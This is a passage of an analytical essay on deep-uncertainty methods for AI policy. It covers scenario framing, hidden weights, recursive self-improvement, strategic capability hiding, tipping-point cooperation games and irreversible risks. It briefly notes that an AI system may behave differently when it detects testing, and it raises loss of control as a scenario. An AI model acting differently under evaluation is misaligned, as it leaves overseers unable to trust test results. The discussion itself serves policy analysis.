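The invented table of release policies lists four futures without probabilities. An official who averages each policy's scores across the four still gives each future a weight of 25 percent. The developer's own tests rank highest on that average.

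Suppose an analyst wants more detail on the worst future, fast progress with a severe hazard, and splits it into three: an attack on the power grid, an engineered virus and an AI system that escapes control. Each policy scores the same in all three as it did in the original. Nobody has learned anything new about the danger, but the three versions together now have half the weight, and the independent test ranks first among the policies.

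A second analyst keeps the original four futures and adds a fifth, in which a foreign rival ignores the pause and releases a dangerous system. In that future, the developer's own tests score 10, the independent test scores 15, and the pause scores 0.

| Futures on the list | Average, developer's own tests | Average, independent test | Average, pause | Best by average | Best by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
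| Original four | 65 | 61.25 | 48.75 | Developer's own tests | Pause |
| Worst future split into three | 43.3 | 49.2 | 47.5 | Independent test | Pause |
| Original four plus the rival | 54 | 52 | 39 | Developer's own tests | Independent test |

Splitting a future does not affect maximin, because the worst scores stay the same. Adding the rival does affect it, because the pause's worst score falls from 40 to 0. Minimax regret picks the independent test on all three lists, but a lobbyist can change its pick by adding a policy. Anyone who knows which rule an agency uses can therefore work out which future or policy to propose adding.

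The weights in an ensemble of 1,000 sampled futures can depend on the units, even though the ensemble looks less arbitrary than a list of four. In the earlier example of scenario discovery, the analysts sampled evenly from doubling times of 2 to 12 months. They could have described the same speeds as 1 to 6 doublings a year, sampled evenly from those, and said just as honestly that they had not favoured any speed. The share of futures with a doubling time under 6.4 months would then rise from 44 percent to about 83 percent. If the independent test failed at the same rates inside and outside the box as before, it would fail in roughly 335 futures instead of 200.

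Like the choice of rule, these weights make no difference when one policy is best in every future.

### How much the framing decides

Decision theorists usually start from a finished table, with options as rows, possible states of the world as columns and results in the cells, and ask which row a rational person would choose. Methods for deep uncertainty mainly help people build the table, and Helgeson concludes that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in building it. Helgeson's account is sympathetic to these methods, but it also gives a reason to scrutinize the choices people make when building the table.

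The policy that analysts test first can shape the scenarios they use to judge the others. Helgeson describes a study of California's water supply that compared 24 strategies under 16 uncertain inputs. The analysts' base case was the strategy that did best on the state's own demand projections. Scenario discovery then produced two scenarios, "Soft Landing" and "Rapid Growth", in which that strategy does badly. Anyone who wanted to judge the other 23 strategies had to use scenarios designed around the base case.

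The same thing can happen with the release table. If a regret above 20 counts as failure, analysts who start with the developer's own tests will warn the minister about fast progress with a severe hazard. Those who start with the pause will warn about a mild hazard at either speed, and those who start with the independent test will warn about fast progress with a mild hazard. The minister could therefore read about a disaster or about useful products kept off the market, depending on where the analysts started, even though the scores are identical.

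Defenders reply that analysts can repeat the search with each policy as the base case. Helgeson notes that this conflicts with a common view among decision theorists that a person should settle on one description of the problem before choosing. For a public decision, this seems a minor drawback, since a minister is better informed after seeing all three warnings than after seeing only one.

Experts also set the range for each uncertainty, and Helgeson observes that a wider range makes a factor more likely to appear in the final description. A narrow range can mislead officials by keeping a factor out. If experts agree that the independent test misses between 40 and 50 percent of dangerous abilities, every future meets the condition that the test misses more than 30 percent, so the algorithm leaves that condition out. The analysts would then report that the policy fails when progress is fast,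 and a minister might never hear that better tests could help.

The model itself also reflects priorities. Helgeson, citing the philosophers Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg, notes that climate modellers inevitably represent some variables more accurately than others, and that the more accurate ones may not be those that matter most for a given decision. A model of AI release would probably represent cyberattacks in detail, because companies test for them, and represent fraud or lost jobs crudely.

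Small differences in how analysts define success can change which policies look best. Helgeson describes a study by Quinn and colleagues of four reservoirs in Vietnam, whose operators had to balance hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi. Subtly different ways of expressing those goals led to significantly different sets of best operating rules.

### "Plausible" as an unstated probability

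When analysts say that an ensemble covers the plausible futures, forecasters object that choosing those futures already means judging how likely they are. The usual reply is that people can agree that something could happen without agreeing how likely it is. This is true, but analysts still need a cutoff. One might drop anything less likely than 1 in 100, and another anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress is 0.08 percent, so the first analyst would drop that catastrophe and the second would keep it.

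The Centre for Future Generations is unusually open about the futures it left out, so outsiders can calculate the effect. Its nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers, and it explains four exclusions that reduce these to 210. AI can speed up AI research at least threefold in half of the original combinations and in 80 percent of the remaining ones. The share rises because two of the exclusions remove three-quarters of the combinations in which AI can't do this.

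An analyst who sampled evenly from the 210 combinations would be treating such a speed-up as 80 percent likely. The Centre made no such claim, and it grouped the remaining combinations into stories instead of counting them.

The Centre also rules out futures without an international agreement in which one developer leads all its competitors by at least a year while the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one. Both conditions can hold if the leading developer is Chinese, at least as the Centre words them, but not if it is American. The exclusion therefore seems to remove futures in which China has a commanding lead, and European officials might want to test those.

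Omitting a future from a set of scenarios can later lead to a claim that it won't happen. The Centre for Future Generations' press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* supports its title by pointing out that every scenario examined brings significant change. But scenarios without likelihoods can't show that a future is impossible, and these show only that the Centre did not write one in which little changes. The claim therefore has to rest on the press release's other argument, that current AI systems are enough to cause major change without further breakthroughs.

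Most critics discuss the methods in general. Helgeson's examples come mainly from water and climate planning, and Mogensen and Thorstad's is a carbon tax. Very few people have criticised the use of these methods on AI, partly because there are so few studies of that kind. The closest examples are the warning in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the methods remain largely untested on advanced AI, and the limitations the Centre lists for its own scenarios.

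### Whose interests the measures count

The Government Office for Science's scenarios leave out British policy, which suits a government department because it controls some of that policy. But for a trade union or a hospital, government policy is one of the main uncertainties, and the scenarios do not help them plan for it.

A scenario that leaves out what existing regulators would do can make a new policy look better than it is. Suppose a proposed rule would prevent 20 units of harm if the government otherwise did nothing, but existing regulators would prevent 12 of those units anyway. Testing the rule against a scenario without those regulators would put its benefit at 20 units, when it would add only 8.

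The Centre's twenty options had to do well across its scenarios and strengthen Europe's strategic position. Its online policy explorer groups them under three aims: building Europe's capacity to compete, defending its digital sovereignty, and leading global governance. These aims are reasonable for a Brussels think tank, but they mean that "robust" is short for "robust for Europe". If using Europe's leverage over chip-making gained Europe 10 units and other countries lost 15 in every scenario, the option would do well in all five scenarios and leave the world worse off each time. Adding more scenarios would not reveal the problem, because the criteria don't measure other countries' losses.

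The Centre's original list of 25 developments included job losses, defined as a rise of at least 5 percentage points in American unemployment because of AI. It left them out of the final nine on the grounds that they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. But two countries with the same AI systems could lose very different numbers of jobs if their labour laws, taxes and training differ. Officials comparing those policies need futures in which job losses vary separately from AI's abilities, as they do in the British scenarios.

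Funders and institutes can influence the results without changing any scores by deciding who builds the scenarios. RAND disclosed a family connection to the industry when it published its study of automated vehicles. The Centre kept people with direct industry affiliations out of its expert group to protect its independence. Its scenario project is listed as *AI scenarios for EU policymakers* on Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable work.

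Excluding industry still leaves contributors with other stakes in the work. The AI Futures Project members who commented on the Centre's drafts expect very fast progress, and Max Reddel, an early advocate of deep-uncertainty methods for AI, wrote the Centre's policy test with five others. There is no sign that any of them distorted the work, but people with a similar outlook tend to overlook the same possibilities.

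### What the defenders reply

Lempert's main answer is "deliberation with analysis", his name for the exchange between participants and analysts in RDM. Participants can revise the framing after they see results. Lempert does not claim that any starting list is neutral. Groups with conflicting views can each add the futures they worry about, then look for a decision they can all accept for different reasons.

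*Astrolabes for the Anthropocene?* (Stanley, 2025), an article on law and climate planning, cites a demonstration in which Lempert and Sara Turner used a simple model of a lake to include several worldviews in one RDM analysis.

The release table shows how this could work. Suppose three groups each insist on a different one of its three lists of futures. By average score, the independent test is best on one list, 2 points behind the leader on another and 3.75 points behind on the third. The developer's own tests fall almost 6 points behind on one list, and the pause more than 16. All three groups could accept the independent test, each giving up less than 4 points on its own list, without agreeing on which futures to include.

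This is a strong reply to complaints about the list of futures, but it assumes that the groups accept the same scores. A group that cares only about the most dangerous future sees a score of 45 for the pause and 25 for the independent test, so it has little reason to compromise.

Defenders also point out that analysts can publish their models for others to rerun. Readers of RAND's vehicle study can enter their own assumptions. In the Centre's policy explorer, readers can filter the twenty options, for example by urgency, but can't change the scores. The Centre's published list of exclusions is more useful to critics, because they can use it to find that only 210 combinations remain.

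Stanley suggests using the law. It could prescribe which futures and policies analysts must consider and who must take part, and require officials to record the pass mark and robustness rule they relied on. American environmental law already requires agencies to consider a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action.

A similar law on AI releases could require the regulator to include a future in which rivals ignore the rule and one in which the hazard turns out to be mild. Legislators would then make some of the choices, but would have to defend them in public. Stanley accepts that reasonable people may still disagree about whether a decision is robust.

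### Who has taken part so far

Outside AI, these methods have been used in public decisions involving many parties. According to Stanley, the US Bureau of Reclamation is using one such tool to help decide how to operate the Colorado River after 2026. The closest AI equivalent is RAND's vehicle study, but Kalra and Groves had already chosen total deaths as the measure by the time RAND published the tool for readers.

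People outside the core team have had more influence on written scenarios. The Centre first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. After experts commented on the drafts, it added a second ending in which the rival powers settle into a lasting standoff.

That is good evidence that participation can change which futures are listed, but the participants were a narrow group. The Centre lists its outside experts mostly under research and policy organisations, and none under a trade union or consumer group. It also reports that the time required kept some experts from taking part fully, which would be a greater obstacle for people whose employers don't pay them to review scenarios.

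Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) describe a workshop at CEPS, another Brussels think tank, where 21 experts and stakeholders explored how AI might affect innovation and jobs in Europe by 2045. The workshop included backcasting, in which people choose an outcome they want and work backwards to the policies that could produce it in each future. This makes the value judgment explicit, because someone has to state the desired outcome.

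The workshop's report, by Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), refers to a Europe that stays competitive, cohesive and human-centred. Those goals can conflict, for instance when automation makes companies more competitive but puts many people out of work. Participants asked only to endorse all three would not have to say which they would give up.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* includes research the British government commissioned on how the public perceived its scenarios. The public could react to the five futures, but experts had already chosen the uncertainties behind them. European officials had a similar role in the Centre's briefings, which, according to Manifund, covered the five scenarios and what each would mean for the officials' work. There appears to be no published AI case in which the people a policy would affect helped choose the measures of its success.

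### Comparison with a stated probability

If a minister announces a 5 percent chance of the worst future, critics can dispute that figure, and anyone can put a different one into the break-even test. Averaging the four futures in the release table gives the worst one a 25 percent chance without stating it. Critics who noticed could easily challenge that figure, since the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent even with rapid progress, though a severe hazard need not mean a disaster on that scale.

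But a stated probability shows only one of the choices. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure covers events that kill more than 10 percent of people alive, so it leaves out mass unemployment and most attacks on hospitals. It also does not show which policies the minister considered or who would bear their costs. An ensemble with published assumptions can show more of this, along with the conditions under which each policy fails.

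Analysts could make an ensemble's weights just as easy to dispute by publishing them. For the release table, they would report that the worst future has a weight of 25 percent on the original list and 50 percent after the split, and that the independent test has the highest average only when that weight is between about 35 and 54 percent. Readers could then see that the split put the independent test first, and ask why the worst future appears three times.

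## Fast, strategic and irreversible developments as limits on adaptive planning

An adaptive plan relies on officials correcting their decisions as evidence arrives. This works if warnings come before the harm, if companies and rival states don't change their behaviour in response to the plan, and if people can recover from mistakes. These conditions mostly hold for an airport runway or a groundwater plan, but all of them are in doubt for advanced AI. The evidence for these doubts comes from companies' own measurements, an economic model and laboratory games about climate change, not from computer studies of adaptive AI policies.

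### Signs that AI research is speeding itself up

Warnings could come too late if AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic reported that in August its systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development while people supervised only the general direction, up from 1 percent in March. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems regularly finished research tasks that would take its staff days. On his weblog, Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

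These figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, not how much faster AI improves as a result. Anthropic also acknowledged using its own models to make its ratings. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed comes closer to measuring that improvement, but its range is wide.

AI did much worse in a METR test based on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that METR estimated the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent of speed-up. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 78 times and a budget of up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions. This was a hard starting point, and the contest may not resemble research at a leading company, but the result is a useful check on the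 companies' own numbers.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their model, which they have only tentatively fitted to published data, follows a loop. More capable AI makes research more productive, research produces more efficient training methods, and those methods produce more capable AI. The loop sustains itself when

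r × u × k > 1

Here u is the rise in research productivity when AI gains one point on an index of benchmark scores, r is the eventual rise in training efficiency from a 1 percent rise in research effort, and k is the number of points AI gains as training efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 6.5 for k, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

They conclude that u has to be at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. This matches the formula if r is 1. A one-point gain then makes research 15 percent more productive, which makes training 15 percent more efficient, which adds 15 × 0.065, or about one more point. They roughly estimate that u has been 9 percent since companies began using AI coding agents, which is too low, but they think it is rising.

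A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 percent, each point of progress from other sources leads to a further 0.6 points, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4. At 12 percent, the total is about 4.5. A government that waited for u to pass 15 percent would therefore miss a large acceleration before then.

The conclusion also depends on r, which nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of training efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The published estimates they cite for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort triples every year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and a required u of about 40 percent. The highest gives an r of about 2.1 and a required u of about 7 percent, and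 in that case the loop would already be sustaining itself.

Several things could still slow the loop. AI might not replace human judgment about which ideas to pursue, and companies might run short of data or of computing power for experiments. By one estimate, experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

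On September 28, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper warning of an "intelligence explosion". They define this as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*). Full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, the group thinks AI could within two years do most AI research projects that now take people months.

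Hinton and his co-authors accept that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns to research could prevent a runaway acceleration. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they consider it possible but unproven. The two groups disagree mainly about how much weight to give it now.

### How a change of pace affects the response

In the earlier example, a government needed safeguards in place by the time AI could do 40-hour tasks, and they took 12 months to set up. With time horizons doubling every four months, the trigger was 5 hours. The table shows what happens if the pace changes once AI reaches the trigger.

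| Pace after the trigger | Time from 5 to 40 hours | Safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last | 15 months | 3 months early |
| Every doubling takes four months | 12 months | On time |
| Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last | 9 months | 3 months late |
| Progress becomes eight times faster | 6 weeks | More than 10 months late |

A government could prepare for the third case by lowering the trigger to a time horizon of about 1.25 hours. In the last case, where two years of progress take three months, time horizons would double 24 times during the 12 months of preparation. The trigger would have to be less than a hundredth of a second. No trigger could work in this case, so a government that takes it seriously has to prepare without waiting for a signal.

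AI might also speed up the response by helping to write and test safeguards, but it would do less to speed up legislation, hiring, public purchasing or agreements between states.

Choosing the wrong signpost could also cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become much better at improving AI without making similar gains on other tasks. A regulator that monitored only AI research benchmarks might then restrict products that were no more dangerous than before.

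Better signposts for the loop would need data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their training efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Hinton and colleagues would make similar reports compulsory and place auditors inside the companies.

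### When companies and rivals read the plan

AI companies can respond to the triggers in an adaptive plan, unlike rainfall in a water agency's plan. Mengesha notes that competition gives companies and states a reason to conceal important capabilities, which makes their commitments less credible.

A company can stay below a trigger without lying. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30 percent of attempts, and the trigger is 50 percent. A company that gives the model one attempt per test reports 30 percent, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts succeeds about 97 percent of the time. A developer can also stop training just below the European Union's computing threshold, then improve the model with methods that use less computing power. An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which would make the results misleading even if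 the company is honest.

Penalties can discourage companies from hiding capabilities if they are likely to be caught. Suppose reporting a capability would trigger a six-month pause that costs a company $1.2 billion. If the company hides the result, auditors catch it a quarter of the time, and it must then pause and pay a fine. Hiding the result is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $3.6 billion. If auditors inside the company would catch it three-quarters of the time, any fine above $400 million is enough.

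Strategic behaviour also changes how analysts should test a policy. In the invented release table, switching to a pause after a warning beat the independent test in the most dangerous future only if fewer than 43 percent of warnings were late. If companies benefit from hiding results, they will do it whenever they can, and most warnings could be late. An analyst who instead drew late warnings at random, say in 20 percent of futures, might recommend the switch.

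A rival state can exploit a pause as well as a trigger. The earlier race models show why each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other, and self-accelerating research makes trust harder. If a rival's research had become eight times faster, it would make as much progress during a six-month pause as it previously made in four years. Hinton and his co-authors warn that a small lead could become a decisive advantage, and that even the prospect of one could cause an international conflict. A state that pauses therefore risks losing more ground to its rivals just as the danger that would justify the pause increases.

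### Games with an unknown danger point

Rivals might still cooperate if they all fear the same disaster, but laboratory experiments suggest that they have to know fairly precisely where the danger begins. Mengesha's evidence comes from *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), in which 500 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15.

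Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that the number lay within a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Players made non-binding pledges before they bought anything.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
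| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, so cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this from the players' incentives. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. With a range of 10, withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so a selfish player buys it if the others do their part. With a range of 20, the expected loss is €0.75, which is less than the chip costs, so the player keeps the money. The break-even range is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

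Under this formula, a loss of €150 instead of €15 would raise the break-even range to 158 chips, and cooperation could survive even the widest range in the experiment. Governments that believed an AI disaster would do far more harm than restraint could therefore cooperate despite much more uncertainty about where the danger begins. This is an extrapolation from the model, since Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 in every game. Buying no chips is also a stable outcome, so the players would still have to trust one another.

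Mengesha cites this study for the claim that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found this only for the location. Their earlier *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation. Negotiators might therefore do more for cooperation by agreeing on which AI capability is dangerous than by agreeing on exactly how bad a disaster would be.

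The players also knew the odds, so they faced ordinary risk. With AI, nobody can say that every possible danger point is equally likely. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they do not know the odds, while others find no significant difference.

Better information can help if it is precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds, in groups of six. The target was either $120 or a random amount averaging $120. Of the groups that knew the target, 90 percent contributed at least $120, compared with 30 percent of those told only that it was between $0 and $240. The share was 40 percent among groups that received a warning halfway through narrowing the range to within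 30 percent of $120, and 70 percent when the warning narrowed it to within 10 percent. There were only ten groups of each kind, and the improvement could be due to chance.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested a warning that the danger was closer than people had thought, which is the more worrying case for AI. The 750 participants played in groups of five. Halfway through, some groups learned that the expected target had risen from 100 tokens to about 150. They contributed more afterwards, but only 28 percent of groups with a moderately precise warning and 36 percent with a very precise one reached 150. Among groups that had faced an uncertain target averaging 150 from the start, 28 percent reached 150. Even when groups knew from the start that the target was exactly 150,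 only 64 percent reached it.

Unlike pledges made at the start, pledges made after the warning predicted what groups contributed. Companies that file planned responses in a registry like Mengesha's should therefore file them again after any serious warning.

### Losses that allow no second attempt

Adaptive planning relies on learning from mistakes to make better decisions later, but some AI mistakes might leave nobody able to make those decisions. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that systems able to build their own successors might make losing control more likely.

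Irreversibility can make it better to wait than to act now. Suppose publishing a model's weights brings 10 units of benefit if the model is safe and 50 units of harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 4 units. Waiting a year loses 2 units but allows a test that would reveal the danger, so waiting is better, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7 units. Without a useful test, waiting would only lose the 2 units. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after only 5 units of harm, publishing now would have an expected value of 8.5 units, and it would make sense to learn from use.

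Most AI accidents so far have been ones people can learn from. Jackson expects that in many futures AI incidents will cost millions to billions of dollars without approaching a global catastrophe, and sees small failures as a possible sign that people are learning to use the technology. Adaptive planning suits those futures, but it becomes a poor guide if officials treat a good record with small accidents as evidence about a large accident that happens in a different way.

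Policies can also close off later choices without a disaster. If a government allows one company to get far ahead in AI, the company may become powerful enough to resist regulation. If a hospital or power company dismisses the staff who can work without AI, it can't quickly stop relying on AI. An adaptive plan should therefore track which options officials still have, as well as the state of the technology.

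The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time its effects are clear, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they prove wrong.

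In adaptive planning, officials decide on a response early and act on it later. But this needs a period in which the evidence is already convincing and control is still possible. Suppose officials would be convinced when AI can do 20-hour tasks, and control becomes impractical at 40 hours. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, they have four months to act. If progress becomes eight times faster, they have about two weeks.

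### Replies and their costs

Adaptive planners can respond faster if they agree on a response and rehearse it beforehand. Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks within a set time, and the nuclear industry's common scale for incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha argues that AI leaves too little time to build such arrangements by trial and error, as other fields did. But countries have been slow to build the capacity that the health regulations require, and a rehearsed response can be the wrong one if the crisis is new. Commitments made in advance help only if they are hard to abandon, as the AI companies' loosened pledges show, but that also makes them hard to correct.

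Governments can also build the capacity to respond before any trigger is reached. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop ways to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concluded in response that some preparation is warranted, although it is much less clear how far automation will speed up AI than whether it is coming. It recommends, among other things, at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to cover an $84 million annual cost on average.

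Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call a broader version "radical optionality". Clark (2026) describes it in *Import AI 456* as governments acquiring now the tools they might need if powerful AI causes a crisis. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who also signed the September paper, supports the idea. The researchers, as quoted in *Import AI*, call the cost "modest, relative to the potential benefits". That claim is easier to accept for expertise and monitoring than for emergency powers, because a government that can stop any training run can also use that power to favour one company or punish a critic.

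Analysts can account for strategic behaviour by modelling the players, so that companies choose what to report and rivals choose whether to exploit a pause. This would correct the mistake of treating late warnings as random. But it also requires estimates of what each player wants and believes, which are among the most disputed quantities in AI policy. Analysts would have to vary these estimates too, and officials might find it harder to understand why a policy failed.

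Changing incentives may do more than predicting the players' behaviour. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement when the danger point is too uncertain to deter anyone, and point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer with the help of trade restrictions. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refuse inspections. This would work only if the countries that make the chips agree, and it may encourage other countries to make their own.

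If no warning can come in time and the loss would be permanent, a government might prefer a precautionary halt. Developers would have to stop unless they could show that continuing was safe, instead of continuing until someone showed it was dangerous. A halt removes the need for a timely trigger, but it delays the benefits of further development, and a halt in one country may hand the lead to a less careful one. A halt also needs its own signpost, because a temporary halt could become permanent without an agreed standard for restarting.

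Early triggers raise the same concern because they can lock in needless restrictions. If a government had set a trigger at the point where AI led 20 percent of AI research, Anthropic would have passed it by August 2026, although Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate is that the feedback loop was not sustaining itself. If progress then slowed, the restrictions might well remain, because officials would be reluctant to take the blame for lifting them and large companies that could afford to comply might like the protection from smaller competitors. There would also be little new evidence that the restricted models were safe, because nobody would be using them.

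Supporters of early triggers can answer that a government can lift a restriction but cannot undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but restrictions can also do permanent harm, for example if people die because a treatment AI would have helped find is delayed. A law could make each restriction expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it with new evidence, and could allow supervised trials to produce that evidence. Companies would lobby hardest as the expiry date approached, so the regulator would need to publish its renewal standard when the restriction began.
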